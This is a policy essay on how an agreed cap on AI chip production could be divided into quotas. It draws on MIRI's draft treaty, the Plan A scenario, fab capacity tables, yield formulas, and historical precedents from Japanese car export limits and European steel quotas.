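# Dividing a capped output of AI chips among producers and countries

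## What a production cap would limit, and who makes AI chips today

A production cap would be an agreed limit on the world's yearly output of AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. No government has adopted one. The idea comes from people who think AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe, and who want governments to limit something they can count. Chips suit that purpose fairly well because training a leading model takes thousands of them, a set of sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, and only a handful of factories can make them.

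A worldwide cap on AI chips must be divided into quotas before it can limit any particular factory. A quota is the amount that one holder may produce in a year. AI chips are made in fabs, factories that build many chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer, and fab managers plan their output in wafers per month. If governments agreed on a cap of five million chips (an invented number), they would still have to decide how much of it to give to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, how much to give to Samsung in South Korea, and whether to give any to a Japanese fab that has yet to reach mass production. Most drafts of such agreements do not yet set out how to divide the total.

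### Proposals that contain a ceiling

The most explicit text on a production cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. The draft relies mainly on a ban on AI training above a set amount of computation, restrictions on research, and inspectors wherever anyone gathers more than 16 H100-equivalents of chips (one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100). The production cap is optional. Under Article VI, paragraph 7, the treaty's governing body, the Executive Council, "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". The limits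 should leave room to replace aging chips and to expand modestly for approved uses. They should also keep any country from building up so many chips, or so much chipmaking capacity, that it could withdraw and reach superintelligence before the others could react.

The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts by consensus. Both must therefore agree to set a cap, and either can block later changes to it. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, where most of the relevant factories and toolmakers are, start without a vote, although the Council may invite other parties to its debates and can admit new members. Scher and colleagues leave its final membership to negotiation.

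The draft contains no rule for dividing the limit, either in Paragraph 7 or elsewhere in its fifteen articles and appendices. Scher and colleagues leave many details to annexes they did not write, and a schedule of quotas would presumably be one of those annexes.

Several other clauses would still indirectly affect how production is divided. Under Article VI, paragraph 2, a fab that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips, which amounts to a quota of zero. Transfers of chips between member countries have a presumption of approval, but each sale of chipmaking equipment needs the consent of the whole Council. Countries outside the agreement face a presumption of denial for both. A country that hoped to enlarge a small chip industry would therefore need the United States and China to agree to every lithography machine it bought from abroad, whatever its quota. Article VIII also restricts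 research into better fabrication and more efficient chip designs, which favours whoever already has the best process when the agreement starts.

A ceiling of "replacement plus modest expansion" would be a deep cut for an industry that has been growing fast, though the phrase sounds close to a freeze. As an invented example, suppose the world made 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 million AI chips over the last five years, and a chip lasts five years. The stock is then 15.5 million chips, and only the oldest half-million wear out next year. Replacing those and adding 5 percent to the stock gives a ceiling of about 1.3 million, some 16 percent of the latest year's output. Counting a fifth of the whole stock as the yearly replacement need instead gives 3.9 million, a little under half of the latest output. Both readings fit the wording of the draft. If output had been flat for five years, the two methods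 would agree, and the ceiling would be a quarter above current production. The faster the industry grew before the agreement, the larger the cuts its members would have to divide, and the more they would care about the rule for dividing them.

Scher and colleagues worry about excess production capacity, but the clause limits output. A cap would discourage new fabs, since companies don't build fabs to leave them idle. It would do nothing about existing fabs that fall idle, which a country could restart if it withdrew. The draft partly addresses this by requiring a withdrawing state to give up or disable its advanced chipmaking equipment, under supervision, during a twelve-month notice period. It is unclear whether a government determined to leave would comply, and Scher and colleagues themselves cite North Korea's exit from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

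Chip output has to be divided only if a policy limits production without banning it. The version of the treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, a companion to the 2025 book of that name by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, carries a note saying that governments could ban the making of new AI chips altogether if monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible. According to the note, the treaty lets production continue because a ban would also prevent new chips from being put to permitted uses.

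The other detailed plan is looser. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly slow AI down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The launch post presents the plan, which the group calls "Plan A", as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario but speaks for himself, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. They instruct chip designers and factories to deliver only to licensed customers, and they station auditors in the factories to ensure that every chip goes to a data centre both sides can inspect.

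None of this caps the number of chips. In the scenario, the output of computing power climbs so steeply through the 2030s that a citizens' dividend pegged to it rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The United States and China instead limit how capable AI systems may be, and they raise that limit together. Other countries join later as observers with almost no vote. In return for keeping the rules, they get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. In Alexander's account, these middle powers receive a share of the benefits but no fixed percentage of the world's computing power or chip production.

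Limits on chip output are a peripheral part of Plan A. Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* discusses the danger that someone could build a secret AI project from consumer hardware such as gaming cards. If consumer output were heading toward about twice its current level, Plan A's response would be to redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI, introduce cap-and-trade, or do both. Under cap-and-trade, an authority sets a total, issues permits that add up to it, and lets the holders trade them. Someone would have to decide who receives the permits initially.

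A short reply to the AI Futures Project's launch post suggests what amounts to a fuller production cap. The commenter prefers a variant, "Plan A*", that would let research on algorithms continue and rely on heavy restrictions on compute supply, and guesses that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years. The reply does not discuss producers.

The missing rule may be part of a wider gap. The review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes in detail how to make computing visible to governments but includes no actual decision procedures, so it contains only half of a deal. MIRI's draft has much the same gap on chip output, since Scher and colleagues specify who decides but not on what basis.

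Dividing AI chip production by country would give very different shares from dividing the chips in use, because the United States buys most of the chips but has so far made few of them. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's current share of the world's AI computing at around 11 percent, measured by electrical power and based on Epoch AI's database of chip owners. In its forecast of where chips will run by 2031, it assumes 15 percent for China, about 5 percent for Europe, 11 percent for the rest of the world and a little under 70 percent for the United States.

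### How an AI chip gets made

Several kinds of factory contribute to one AI chip, often in different countries, and a cap could apply at any of them.

Production starts with the logic wafer, which carries the processors. Over roughly three months, a fab builds transistors and wiring layer by layer on a silicon disc 300 millimetres across. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Engineers name each process generation, or node, in nanometres, and a smaller number means a denser chip. AI processors are about as large as a lithography machine can print in one piece, so a wafer fits only about sixty processors the size of an H100. Some of those fail, and the share that works is called the yield.

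The memory comes from other companies' fabs. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of eight, twelve or more thin memory chips, with connections running vertically through them. Two or three companies dominate the supply.

Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the processor and several memory stacks sit side by side on a thin slab of silicon with very dense wiring. Mistakes are expensive because one bad joint can ruin a working processor and several working stacks. Manufacturers test the parts before packaging and the whole unit afterwards, and units that pass go to the companies that assemble servers. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors follow the entire sequence, from the making of HBM and logic chips through testing, packaging and assembly.

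The slowest step sets the output of the whole chain. According to TSMC, that step was packaging in 2023 and 2024. Since then the shortage seems to have moved upstream. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told investors in January 2026 that his customers' customers saw TSMC's silicon as their bottleneck. A few months earlier, the memory maker SK Hynix had announced that it had sold its whole output for 2026. Both companies sell the product they describe as scarce, so their statements are weak evidence of how large each shortage is. Most likely, advanced logic wafers and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) both limit output in late 2026, and packaging is less of a problem than it was. It is hard to tell from the companies' disclosures whether wafers or HBM are in shorter supply.

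This matters less if the cap is low. Suppose the world has enough logic wafers for 120 units of AI chips a year, enough packaging for 110 and enough memory for 100 (invented numbers again). Output is then 100. A cap of 130 would change nothing, while a cap of 80 would leave spare capacity at every step and become the bottleneck. An agreement to "freeze production at present levels" would be harder to apply, because a logic producer could claim to be at 120 while an inspector counting finished chips would find 100. The difference is fab capacity for which there is no memory.

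### The fabs outside China

The industry is most concentrated in logic chips. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that TSMC made around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips for AI. Most AI chips, they wrote, came from versions of its 5-nanometre node, which probably only two or three plants could run. Newer designs have been moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre node, which is also mostly in Taiwan. China has its own supply chain, which produces some notable AI chips.

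No sharp technical line separates fabs that can make AI chips from those that cannot. Nvidia made its V100, a data-centre AI chip of 2017, on a 12-nanometre process, its A100 of 2020 on a 7-nanometre process and its H100 on a refined 5-nanometre process. A 12-nanometre fab could therefore make AI chips today, but they would be poor ones, since the V100 is about an eighth as fast as the H100 on the usual half-precision measure. The last column of the table shows whether a site's process could produce AI logic that a data-centre owner would now want to buy. The capacities are the companies' own plans, with their dates, and cover every kind of chip made at the site.

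| Producer and site | Node | Status | Capacity, wafers per month | Competitive AI logic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Taiwan (Hsinchu, Tainan, Kaohsiung) | 5, 3 and 2 nm | In production | No company figure by site | Yes; most of world supply |
| TSMC, Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | In production since late 2024 | About 50,000 with the second fab (2022 plan) | Yes |
| TSMC, Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Production due in 2027 | Included above | Yes, once open |
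| TSMC, Arizona, third fab | 2 nm and A16 | Ground broken April 2025; volume due by about 2030 | No company figure | Yes, once open |
| TSMC, Kumamoto, first fab | 28/22 and 16/12 nm | In production since late 2024 | Over 100,000 with the second fab (2024 plan) | No |
| TSMC, Kumamoto, second fab | 7/6 nm in the 2024 plan; 3 nm in the plan of February 2026 | Not yet in production at the time of that plan | Included above, before the change of node | Yes, if the 3 nm plan holds |
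| TSMC, Dresden | 28/22 and 16/12 nm | Production due in late 2027 | 40,000 (2023 plan) | No |
| Samsung, South Korea | 5 to 2 nm | In production | No company figure by site | Yes |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2 nm | Production planned to start in 2026 | No company figure | Yes, once open |
| Intel, Arizona | 18A (roughly 2 nm class) | In production since 2025 | No company figure | Yes; so far mainly Intel's own processors |
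| Rapidus, Hokkaido | 2 nm | Pilot line since 2025; mass production planned for 2027 | No established output | Yes, if it succeeds |

TSMC's Taiwanese fabs matter most to any cap, but the company does not publish their capacity site by site. Even an accurate capacity figure would overstate the output of AI chips, because the same lines also make processors for phones and laptops. A foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, as TSMC does) can shift wafers from one use to the other as orders change. A fab could therefore comply with a cap on AI chips by making more phone chips, and keep all its equipment in working order. Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that inspectors could easily distinguish finished AI chips from the other processors by their large HBM capacity and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

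Arizona is the main exception to Taiwan's dominance, though so far it trails TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. In April, The Monexus (2026) reported that the Phoenix site was producing at the node used for the last generation of leading AI chips, with the next node due there within eighteen months. TSMC's date for the third fab is "by the end of the decade", which The Monexus took to mean 2028 at the earliest and more plausibly 2030. The outlet is little known, and it places 2-nanometre production in Tainan, whereas TSMC's 2-nanometre fabs are in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. However, its date for the third fab agrees with a trade-press report by Zuhair. *TSMC Is No Longer Reluctant To Produce Advanced Chips In The US* cites a TSMC vice president as saying that the plant will make A16 chips, the generation after 2 nanometres, by 2030. Chips also need packaging after fabrication, and Nvidia's first Arizona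 wafers, produced in 2025, still had to go to Taiwan for it.

The fabs in Kumamoto and Dresden show that a country can host chip production without being able to make advanced AI chips. The first Kumamoto fab and the Dresden fab mainly serve car makers and industrial customers, using nodes that went into leading products a decade or more ago. MIRI's draft would still affect them, because it defines "advanced computer chips" as anything made at 28 nanometres or better and controls the sale of such chips to countries outside the agreement. But the production limit in paragraph 7 covers only AI chips, so a cap would not affect either fab's ordinary business. TSMC planned in 2024 to make 6- and 7-nanometre chips at the second Kumamoto fab, but in February 2026 Wei told Japan's prime minister that the company intended to make 3-nanometre chips there. That change would turn a plant on the margin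 of AI production into a fully capable one, so an allocation based on the 2024 plan would have given Japan too little.

Samsung, Intel and Rapidus have process nodes advanced enough for AI chips, or say they will, but so far they have made few of the AI chips that matter. Samsung's largest known order for its Texas plant is a $16.5 billion contract, made public in July 2025, to produce processors for Tesla. Some of these will go into cars and robots, and whether those count as AI chips depends on a definition that Scher and colleagues leave to an annex. Alexander lists Intel beside TSMC among the few companies able to make AI chips. That is a fair description of Intel's capability, but Intel had TSMC fabricate its own Gaudi 3 accelerator. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with government backing, showed its first working 2-nanometre transistors in July 2025. If a cap began before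 Rapidus started mass production, the company would have a fab and a national government behind it, but no past output to support its claim to a share.

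## What a quota counts: wafers, working chips or computing power

The agreement must settle what to count before a producer's past output can be turned into a quota. The optional cap in the MIRI draft applies to the yearly production of AI chips, which, read literally, means a number of chips. Elsewhere in the draft, Scher and colleagues measure groups of chips in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power. A fab manager would find it more natural to count wafers. The choice of unit affects which producers gain from a quota of a given size and how each then tries to get more out of it.

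| Unit | What an inspector could count | How a holder gets more out of the quota |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers started | Wafers entering the production line | Denser nodes, higher yield, better designs |
| Working chips | Chips that pass the electrical test after fabrication | Larger and faster chips |
| Packaged AI chips | Finished units with memory attached, by serial number | More processors and memory in each package |
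| H100-equivalents | Finished units, multiplied by a rating for each design | Improvements that the rating leaves out |

Wafers look easiest to count, because they travel through a fab in sealed carriers and the fab's software logs every step. An inspector would need access to those logs. Epoch AI, a research group, has to estimate TSMC's wafer counts by dividing the revenue from each node by an assumed price per wafer, which for 3-nanometre wafers is between $17,000 and $22,000. For a hypothetical $10 billion in revenue, that price range alone puts the count between 455,000 and 588,000 wafers. The agreement would also have to specify which wafers count towards the quota. Epoch AI's data on chip components, for example, separates logic wafers from the CoWoS wafers on which TSMC joins processors to memory.

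### How much computing power comes from a wafer

The number of chips that fit on a wafer depends mainly on their area. *SIAM* (2021), a paper on AI chips assembled from smaller pieces, uses this approximation:

chips per wafer ≈ πD × (D/4A − 1/√(2A))

D is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one chip. The formula divides the wafer's area by the chip's and subtracts an allowance for incomplete chips around the rim. It gives 64 complete chips for a 300-millimetre wafer and a chip of 800 square millimetres, which is close to the size of an H100.

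Some of those chips will have defects. The simplest estimate of the share that works, which *SIAM* also uses, is:

yield = e^(−A × d)

Here d is the average number of defects per unit of area. The formula assumes that defects occur at random and that a single defect ruins a chip, so yield falls steeply as chips get larger. *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023) gives figures for the WSE-2, a processor made by the American company Cerebras that fills most of a wafer. Each of its repeating sections covers 5.1 square centimetres, and TSMC's 7-nanometre process had 0.09 defects per square centimetre. The simple formula gives a yield of 63 percent for such a section, and more elaborate models give around 60 percent.

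Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips untouched. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for chipmaking, allows for this with the formula (1 + A × d/c)^(−c), where a lower c means more clustering. For a chip of 8 square centimetres and 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the simple formula predicts a yield of 20 percent, while the clustered one predicts 28 percent if c is 3. In a fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month, the difference is about 48,000 chips a month. An inspector who counted wafers and used a formula to estimate the number of working chips could therefore overlook a very large diversion.

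Inspectors would do better to watch the electrical test in which the fab sorts good chips from bad. Even there, designers have some control over what counts as working, because they build spare circuits into large chips and switch off the faulty circuits.

The next table compares two invented fabs that start the same number of wafers and make chips of the same size. Fab A has fewer defects and a denser node, which makes each of its chips faster.

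| | Fab A | Fab B |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started per month | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chips per wafer | 64 | 64 |
| Defects per square centimetre | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Yield | 45% | 20% |
| Working chips per month | 288,000 | 129,000 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 1 | 0.3 |
| H100-equivalents per month | 288,000 | 39,000 |

On the same number of wafers, Fab A delivers more than seven times the computing power of Fab B. Chip speed accounts for more of this difference than yield does. Suppose Fab B's older process had fewer defects than Fab A's, as mature processes often do, with only 0.05 per square centimetre. Its yield would be 67 percent, and it would produce 429,000 working chips, 50 percent more than Fab A, but less than half of Fab A's total computing power. Which fab was the larger producer would then depend on whether the agreement counted chips or computing power.

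Under a wafer quota, Fab B's owner would have a strong reason to convert to the denser node, since each permitted wafer would then carry several times as much computing power. If all producers did this, the world's output of computing power would rise while the number of wafers stayed the same. Fabs that could not convert, including China's for now, would get less computing power from each wafer than those that did.

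Fab A could also get more computing power from each wafer by making smaller chips. If it shrank its chip to 400 square millimetres and joined two in each package, 143 would fit on a wafer and 67 percent would work. That would make 48 pairs, compared with 29 full-sized chips before, and give two-thirds more computing power.

Joining the pieces also causes losses. *Wafer-scale Computing* describes a university prototype in which more than 99.99 percent of connections worked, but because each small chip had over 2,000 connections, only 81 percent of the chips bonded without a fault. A better bonding method later raised that share to 99.998 percent. An agreement that counted packaged units would not count these losses toward the quota. It would also count a package with two large processors, such as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as a single unit.

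A quota counted in chips, packaged or not, allows more computing power as designs improve. In the largest AI clusters, performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the same number of chips would provide twice the computing power after eighteen months and ten times as much after five years.

### Japanese cars under a limit on numbers

Designers would improve their chips anyway, but a limit on the number of chips probably gives them an extra reason to do so. The best evidence comes from Japan's limit on car exports to the United States. Japan announced the limit in May 1981, while Congress was considering import quotas, and set it at 1.68 million cars for the first year. Its trade ministry divided the total among the car makers in fixed proportions. The limit applied to the number of cars, regardless of their price.

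In *Voluntary Export Restraint in U.S. Autos, 1980-81*, the economist Robert Feenstra (1984) estimated how the prices of 22 Japanese models varied with features such as weight, horsepower and air-conditioning. This method, called hedonic regression, let him separate price increases that reflected better cars from those that did not. The average price of the Japanese cars rose 19.8 percent between 1980 and 1981. Prices of small American cars rose 11.4 percent, which Feenstra took as general inflation in car prices, so he attributed the remaining 8.4 points to the export limit. The quality of the Japanese cars rose 5.3 points more than that of the small American ones, so by this estimate, better quality accounted for about two-thirds of the price increase that the limit caused. Two of the most expensive models, the Toyota Cressida and the Datsun 810 Maxima, had the largest sales gains of any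 established model. The Cressida had become heavier and more powerful, and the Maxima now had air-conditioning and an automatic transmission as standard.

The two-thirds figure depends heavily on which cars are used for comparison. The price of large American cars rose 16.8 percent that year, and their quality rose 4.7 percent. If they are the comparison, the limit would explain only 3 points of the price increase, and quality would account for a little under half of it.

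Feenstra's later studies provide stronger evidence. *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos* (Feenstra 1988) compared the cars with Japanese compact trucks, which faced a 25 percent tariff but no limit on numbers. The cars improved substantially between 1979 and 1985, while the evidence for trucks was ambiguous. *Measuring the Welfare Effect of Quality Change* (Feenstra 1993) also tracked the cars year by year. Their quality index rose 1.3 percent in 1980, before the limit, and 7.4 percent in 1981. It then rose 3 to 5 percent a year, and by 1985 it was 26 percent above its 1980 level.

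In theory, these results arise because a limit on the number of units makes the right to sell each one valuable, and sellers add roughly the same amount to every price. Feenstra put that amount at $434 a car in 1981 and about $1,100 in 1984. An extra $1,100 raises the price of a $5,000 car by 22 percent and that of a $10,000 car by 11 percent, so the better car becomes relatively cheaper and buyers shift towards it. A percentage tariff raises both prices in the same proportion, so it does not cause this shift.

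The same reasoning applies to a quota on AI chips or wafers. At hypothetical prices, a $40,000 chip with four times the performance of a $10,000 chip offers the same performance per dollar. If the quota added $5,000 to the price of each, the faster chip would be better value, and buyers would have little reason to choose the cheaper one. But the car studies are a poor guide to the size of the effect. Chip designers can multiply performance in a few years, which car makers could not, but they already sell mostly top-end products, so they have fewer cheap models to drop. The draft's restrictions on chip research would slow the upgrading without removing the incentive.

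### Rating chips by computing power

A quota in H100-equivalents would close off most of these routes, because a faster chip would use up more of the quota. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That gives a Total Processing Performance of 15,824, which is trillions of operations a second (989) multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits (16).

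The two measures match for the H100 but can differ for other designs. A chip could match the H100 on 16-bit numbers and also perform 8,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which AI companies increasingly use. It would count as one H100-equivalent on the first measure and two on the second. The draft joins the measures with "or" and doesn't say which one applies.

Researchers with no quota at stake have already changed how they calculate H100-equivalents. In October 2024, *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024), a study for Epoch AI, based them on 16-bit performance. Epoch AI now uses 8-bit performance in its chip sales data. An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the change halves the rating of any chip that gains no speed from the shorter format.

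Counting operations per second also leaves out memory and the links between chips. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think those features matter less in training, but the omission is more serious for running AI systems. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that includes memory and communication, and found that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of 8-bit capacity could therefore do about three-quarters more of this work than a year earlier.

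A quota on computing power would give designers a reason to improve whatever the formula leaves out. American export rules already set limits on Total Processing Performance, and Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with them, according to IFP, an American think tank. The H20 performs far fewer operations per second than an H100, but it has faster memory.

The authority running the cap would therefore have to revise its ratings regularly, and each revision would change how many chips producers could make. Suppose a producer has a quota of one million H100-equivalents and makes a chip rated at 2.5, so it could build 400,000. If a new formula rated the same chip at 4, it could build only 250,000, although neither the cap nor its share had changed. Producers would lobby over the formula as hard as over the quotas. In the MIRI draft, a technical body would probably set the ratings, and either the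 United States or China could veto a revision that hurt its own producers. Revising the ratings on fixed dates and guaranteeing each design's rating for a year or two would let producers plan, but the ratings would become somewhat less accurate between revisions.

### Phone chips and AI chips on the same lines

Whatever unit the quota uses, the agreement needs a test for which output counts. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors are made on versions of TSMC's 4-nanometre process, while AMD's MI350 and Google's TPUv7 use 3 nanometres. Until the end of 2025, AI chips took a relatively small share of advanced logic wafers, and Epoch AI judged that AI chip designers could expand that share by outbidding other customers, such as phone makers. The share is now rising fast, and analysts expected AI customers to take about 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026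 and 86 percent in 2027.

A quota on all wafers made at a given process node would spare inspectors from having to tell AI wafers from others, but it would limit AI chips poorly. If AI chips took 60 of every 100 wafers, their designers could outbid phone makers for the other 40 and raise AI chip output by two-thirds without breaking the quota.

Inspectors inside the fab could identify AI chips by registering each chip design and checking the masks, the patterned plates that the lithography machines print from. Each design has its own set of masks, so if the designer discloses the design, inspectors can tell which chips a wafer will become. They could not identify AI chips by their HBM at this stage, because it is added later.

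Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from others. For data centres, they avoid the problem by adding up the computing power of everything in a cluster. Applied to a fab's output, the same method would use up quota on chips that nobody could easily train a large model on. To illustrate with invented numbers, 200 million phone processors rated at 0.02 H100-equivalents each would use up 4 million H100-equivalents of quota. A minimum rating per chip would exclude phone processors. The draft already uses one H100-equivalent as the threshold above which governments should try to monitor sales, but the H20 would fall well below that. A workable test might count any chip that is either above the minimum or packaged with HBM.

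The draft's wider category of "advanced computer chips", which covers chips made at 28 nanometres and below, would be a poor basis for a production quota. It would count the ordinary output of TSMC's first Kumamoto fab and its Dresden fab, so Japan and Germany would need quota for factories that make no AI chips.

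## Who holds the quota: foundries, chip designers or states

Quotas could go to foundries such as TSMC, chip designers such as Nvidia, or states. The choice determines who is responsible for overproduction and, largely, who earns the extra profit from scarcity. Scher and colleagues assign most duties in their draft to governments, which promise to control the companies in their jurisdiction, but they do not specify who would hold quotas under the optional cap.

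### Foundries

If foundries held the quotas, the governing body would give TSMC, Samsung and a few other companies an annual quota each. Each company would divide its quota among its fabs, where inspectors would count the chips produced. There would be few companies to monitor, and one that exceeded its quota could hardly blame anyone else.

The foundry would also decide which customers got less than they wanted. TSMC already makes such choices, because its customers want more than it can produce. According to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the American think tank CNAS, TSMC reportedly turned down requests for more capacity from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which helps Google build its AI chips. It was also reserving capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices. A cap would make these decisions more important, because a refused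 customer could not count on a new fab to supply it later.

The European Community set company quotas for steel production from 1980 to 1988. The European Commission imposed them on 31 October 1980, after demand and prices fell sharply in the third quarter, according to an opinion written for the European Court of Justice. Article 58 of the 1951 *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community*, as published on EUR-Lex, allowed the Commission to act in a "manifest crisis" and required it to set quotas "on an equitable basis", after studies made jointly with the producers.

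The European Commission gave the steel quotas directly to companies. For each group of products, it took a firm's output in a reference period between 1977 and 1980 and cut it by a percentage that it reset every quarter. Alpha Steel challenged its quota for the second quarter of 1981 in court. The Commission had started from a reference production of 80,803 tonnes (Reischl, 1981, *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Reischl*), so a hypothetical cut of 20 percent would have left the company 64,642 tonnes. Some firms later obtained supplementary quotas, which reduced the other firms' shares, and *Commission Decision No 1243/85/ECSC* (European Commission, 1985) limited that loss to 3 percent a quarter.

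To check output, the European Commission required steelmakers to keep standard records, including a numbered log of every cast, daily production by shift and machine, stock movements, and invoices for raw materials, electricity, gas and oxygen. A mill that left steel out of its production log would still have had to explain why it used more electricity than its reported output required. Inspectors could similarly compare a fab's wafer logs with its use of power, process gases and masks.

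Many firms overproduced anyway. By February 1983 the Commission had fined 18 companies, 11 of them Italian, for exceeding their quotas, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1983), the record of Britain's Parliament. The fines totalled about 45.6 million ECU (the European currency unit, a forerunner of the euro), and the German company Klöckner accounted for 33.4 million of that. One case before the European Court of Justice concerned a fine of 82.5 ECU for each of 2,007 excess tonnes, or about 166,000 ECU. The court had already ruled that the Commission need not exempt steel made for export. In another case, a firm had bought quota from other companies and carried over unused quota from the previous quarter, but still produced more than its allotment. The fines cover only the overproduction that the Commission detected and punished, so they don't measure how much steel escaped its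 records.

Governments wanted to know what their countries had received. Hansard (1980) records that a British member of Parliament asked in November 1980 what quotas the government had agreed for the United Kingdom. Three years later, according to Hansard, a minister told Parliament that he had no breakdown by country and that each company's quota was commercially confidential. AI chip quotas would be harder to keep secret, because TSMC's quota would reveal most of Taiwan's output and governments that worry about one another's AI programmes would insist on seeing the figures.

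Producers can also learn from company quotas how to divide a market among themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 18 July 1990* concerned an agreement and concerted practices among European stainless steel makers. A later decision on steel beam makers, available in EUR-Lex, mentions that the industry still used the quota system's label "Category III" after the system had ended. This danger is smaller in advanced logic chips because TSMC already faces so little competition.

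The steel system ended on 30 June 1988. Kenneth Clarke, the British minister, welcomed this because the quotas had kept British producers from exploiting their competitive position (Hansard, 1988). Article 58 had made the quotas fairly easy to end, because they lapsed if a government proposed ending them, unless a majority of the Council voted to keep them. The MIRI draft has the opposite default, because a cap in force stays the same unless both the United States and China consent to change it.

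The European steel quotas are good evidence that an authority can set and police limits for each company, even when there are many small mills. But the European Commission had powers that a worldwide body would probably lack. It could fine companies directly, and they could appeal to a court whose rulings were binding. A chip agreement would need national laws to do the same, so the governments of Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would be involved even if foundries held the quotas. The temptation to cheat would also be greater, because Europe limited steel during a slump, whereas a cap on AI chips would force fabs to turn away eager customers.

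### Chip designers

A designer quota would go to the companies whose chips compete for fab capacity, mainly Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Nvidia, for example, would divide its quota among its designs and then place orders with foundries. Inspectors would still have to count wafers in the fabs, because most designers own no fabs. They could count each wafer against a designer's quota by checking which registered masks were used to make it.

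Designers reserve capacity years ahead. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in the six months to the end of October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Much of the latest increase was for memory. Nvidia has also made agreements worth nearly $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*. It is investing billions more in packaging at another company, SPIL. A company that fails to reserve enough capacity can lose output. CNAS reported that analysts had cut their forecast of Google's 2026 production from four million chips to three million, reportedly because Google lacked packaging capacity.

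A designer's share depends heavily on which part of the supply chain one measures. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic production.

Shares of finished chips are easier to compare. The table uses a forecast for high-end AI chips in cloud data centres by DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, which the news site UDN published in *2027年高階AI加速器突破2500萬顆 ASIC出貨首超GPU*. The 2026 figures are calculated from the forecast's 2027 volumes and growth rates.

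| Designer | 2026, millions of chips | 2026 share | 2027 forecast, millions | 2027 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 7.7 | 49% | 9.1 | 35% |
| Google | 3.4 | 22% | 8.0 | 31% |
| Amazon | 1.5 | 9% | 2.6 | 10% |
| Huawei | 1.2 | 8% | 2.1 | 8% |
| All others, including AMD | 2.0 | 13% | 4.2 | 16% |

If an agreement froze output and shares at their 2026 levels, Nvidia would produce about 15 percent less in 2027 than DIGITIMES expects, and Google 57 percent less. Giving the quotas to chip designers would therefore fix shares that are changing quickly. In August 2026, Morgan Stanley expected AMD to gain packaging share at Nvidia's expense in 2027 (Yang 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*). In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen 2026) cited supply-chain sources who said that Amazon's chip unit had obtained more 3-nanometre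 capacity. If the foundries held the quotas, such shifts could continue under the cap.

Some chips have more than one plausible designer. Epoch AI's *Methodology* credits Google with all the components in its TPU chips, although Broadcom has long helped develop them. An agreement that gave the quota to Broadcom instead would let Broadcom offer it to another client if Google refused Broadcom's terms.

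A designer quota would do little to determine where chips are made. Nvidia could make its whole quota in Taiwan one year and move part of it to Arizona the next. Packaging is already spreading beyond TSMC. DIGITIMES expects TSMC to package 85.8 percent of high-end AI chips in 2027, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. DIGITIMES also expects Amazon to use an Intel packaging method for some of its chips in the first half of that year, and Google to follow in 2028. Japan could pay for a new fab and find that no designer wanted to use its quota there. The United States would get a large share of the quota because nearly all the large designers outside China are based there, while Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would get almost none.

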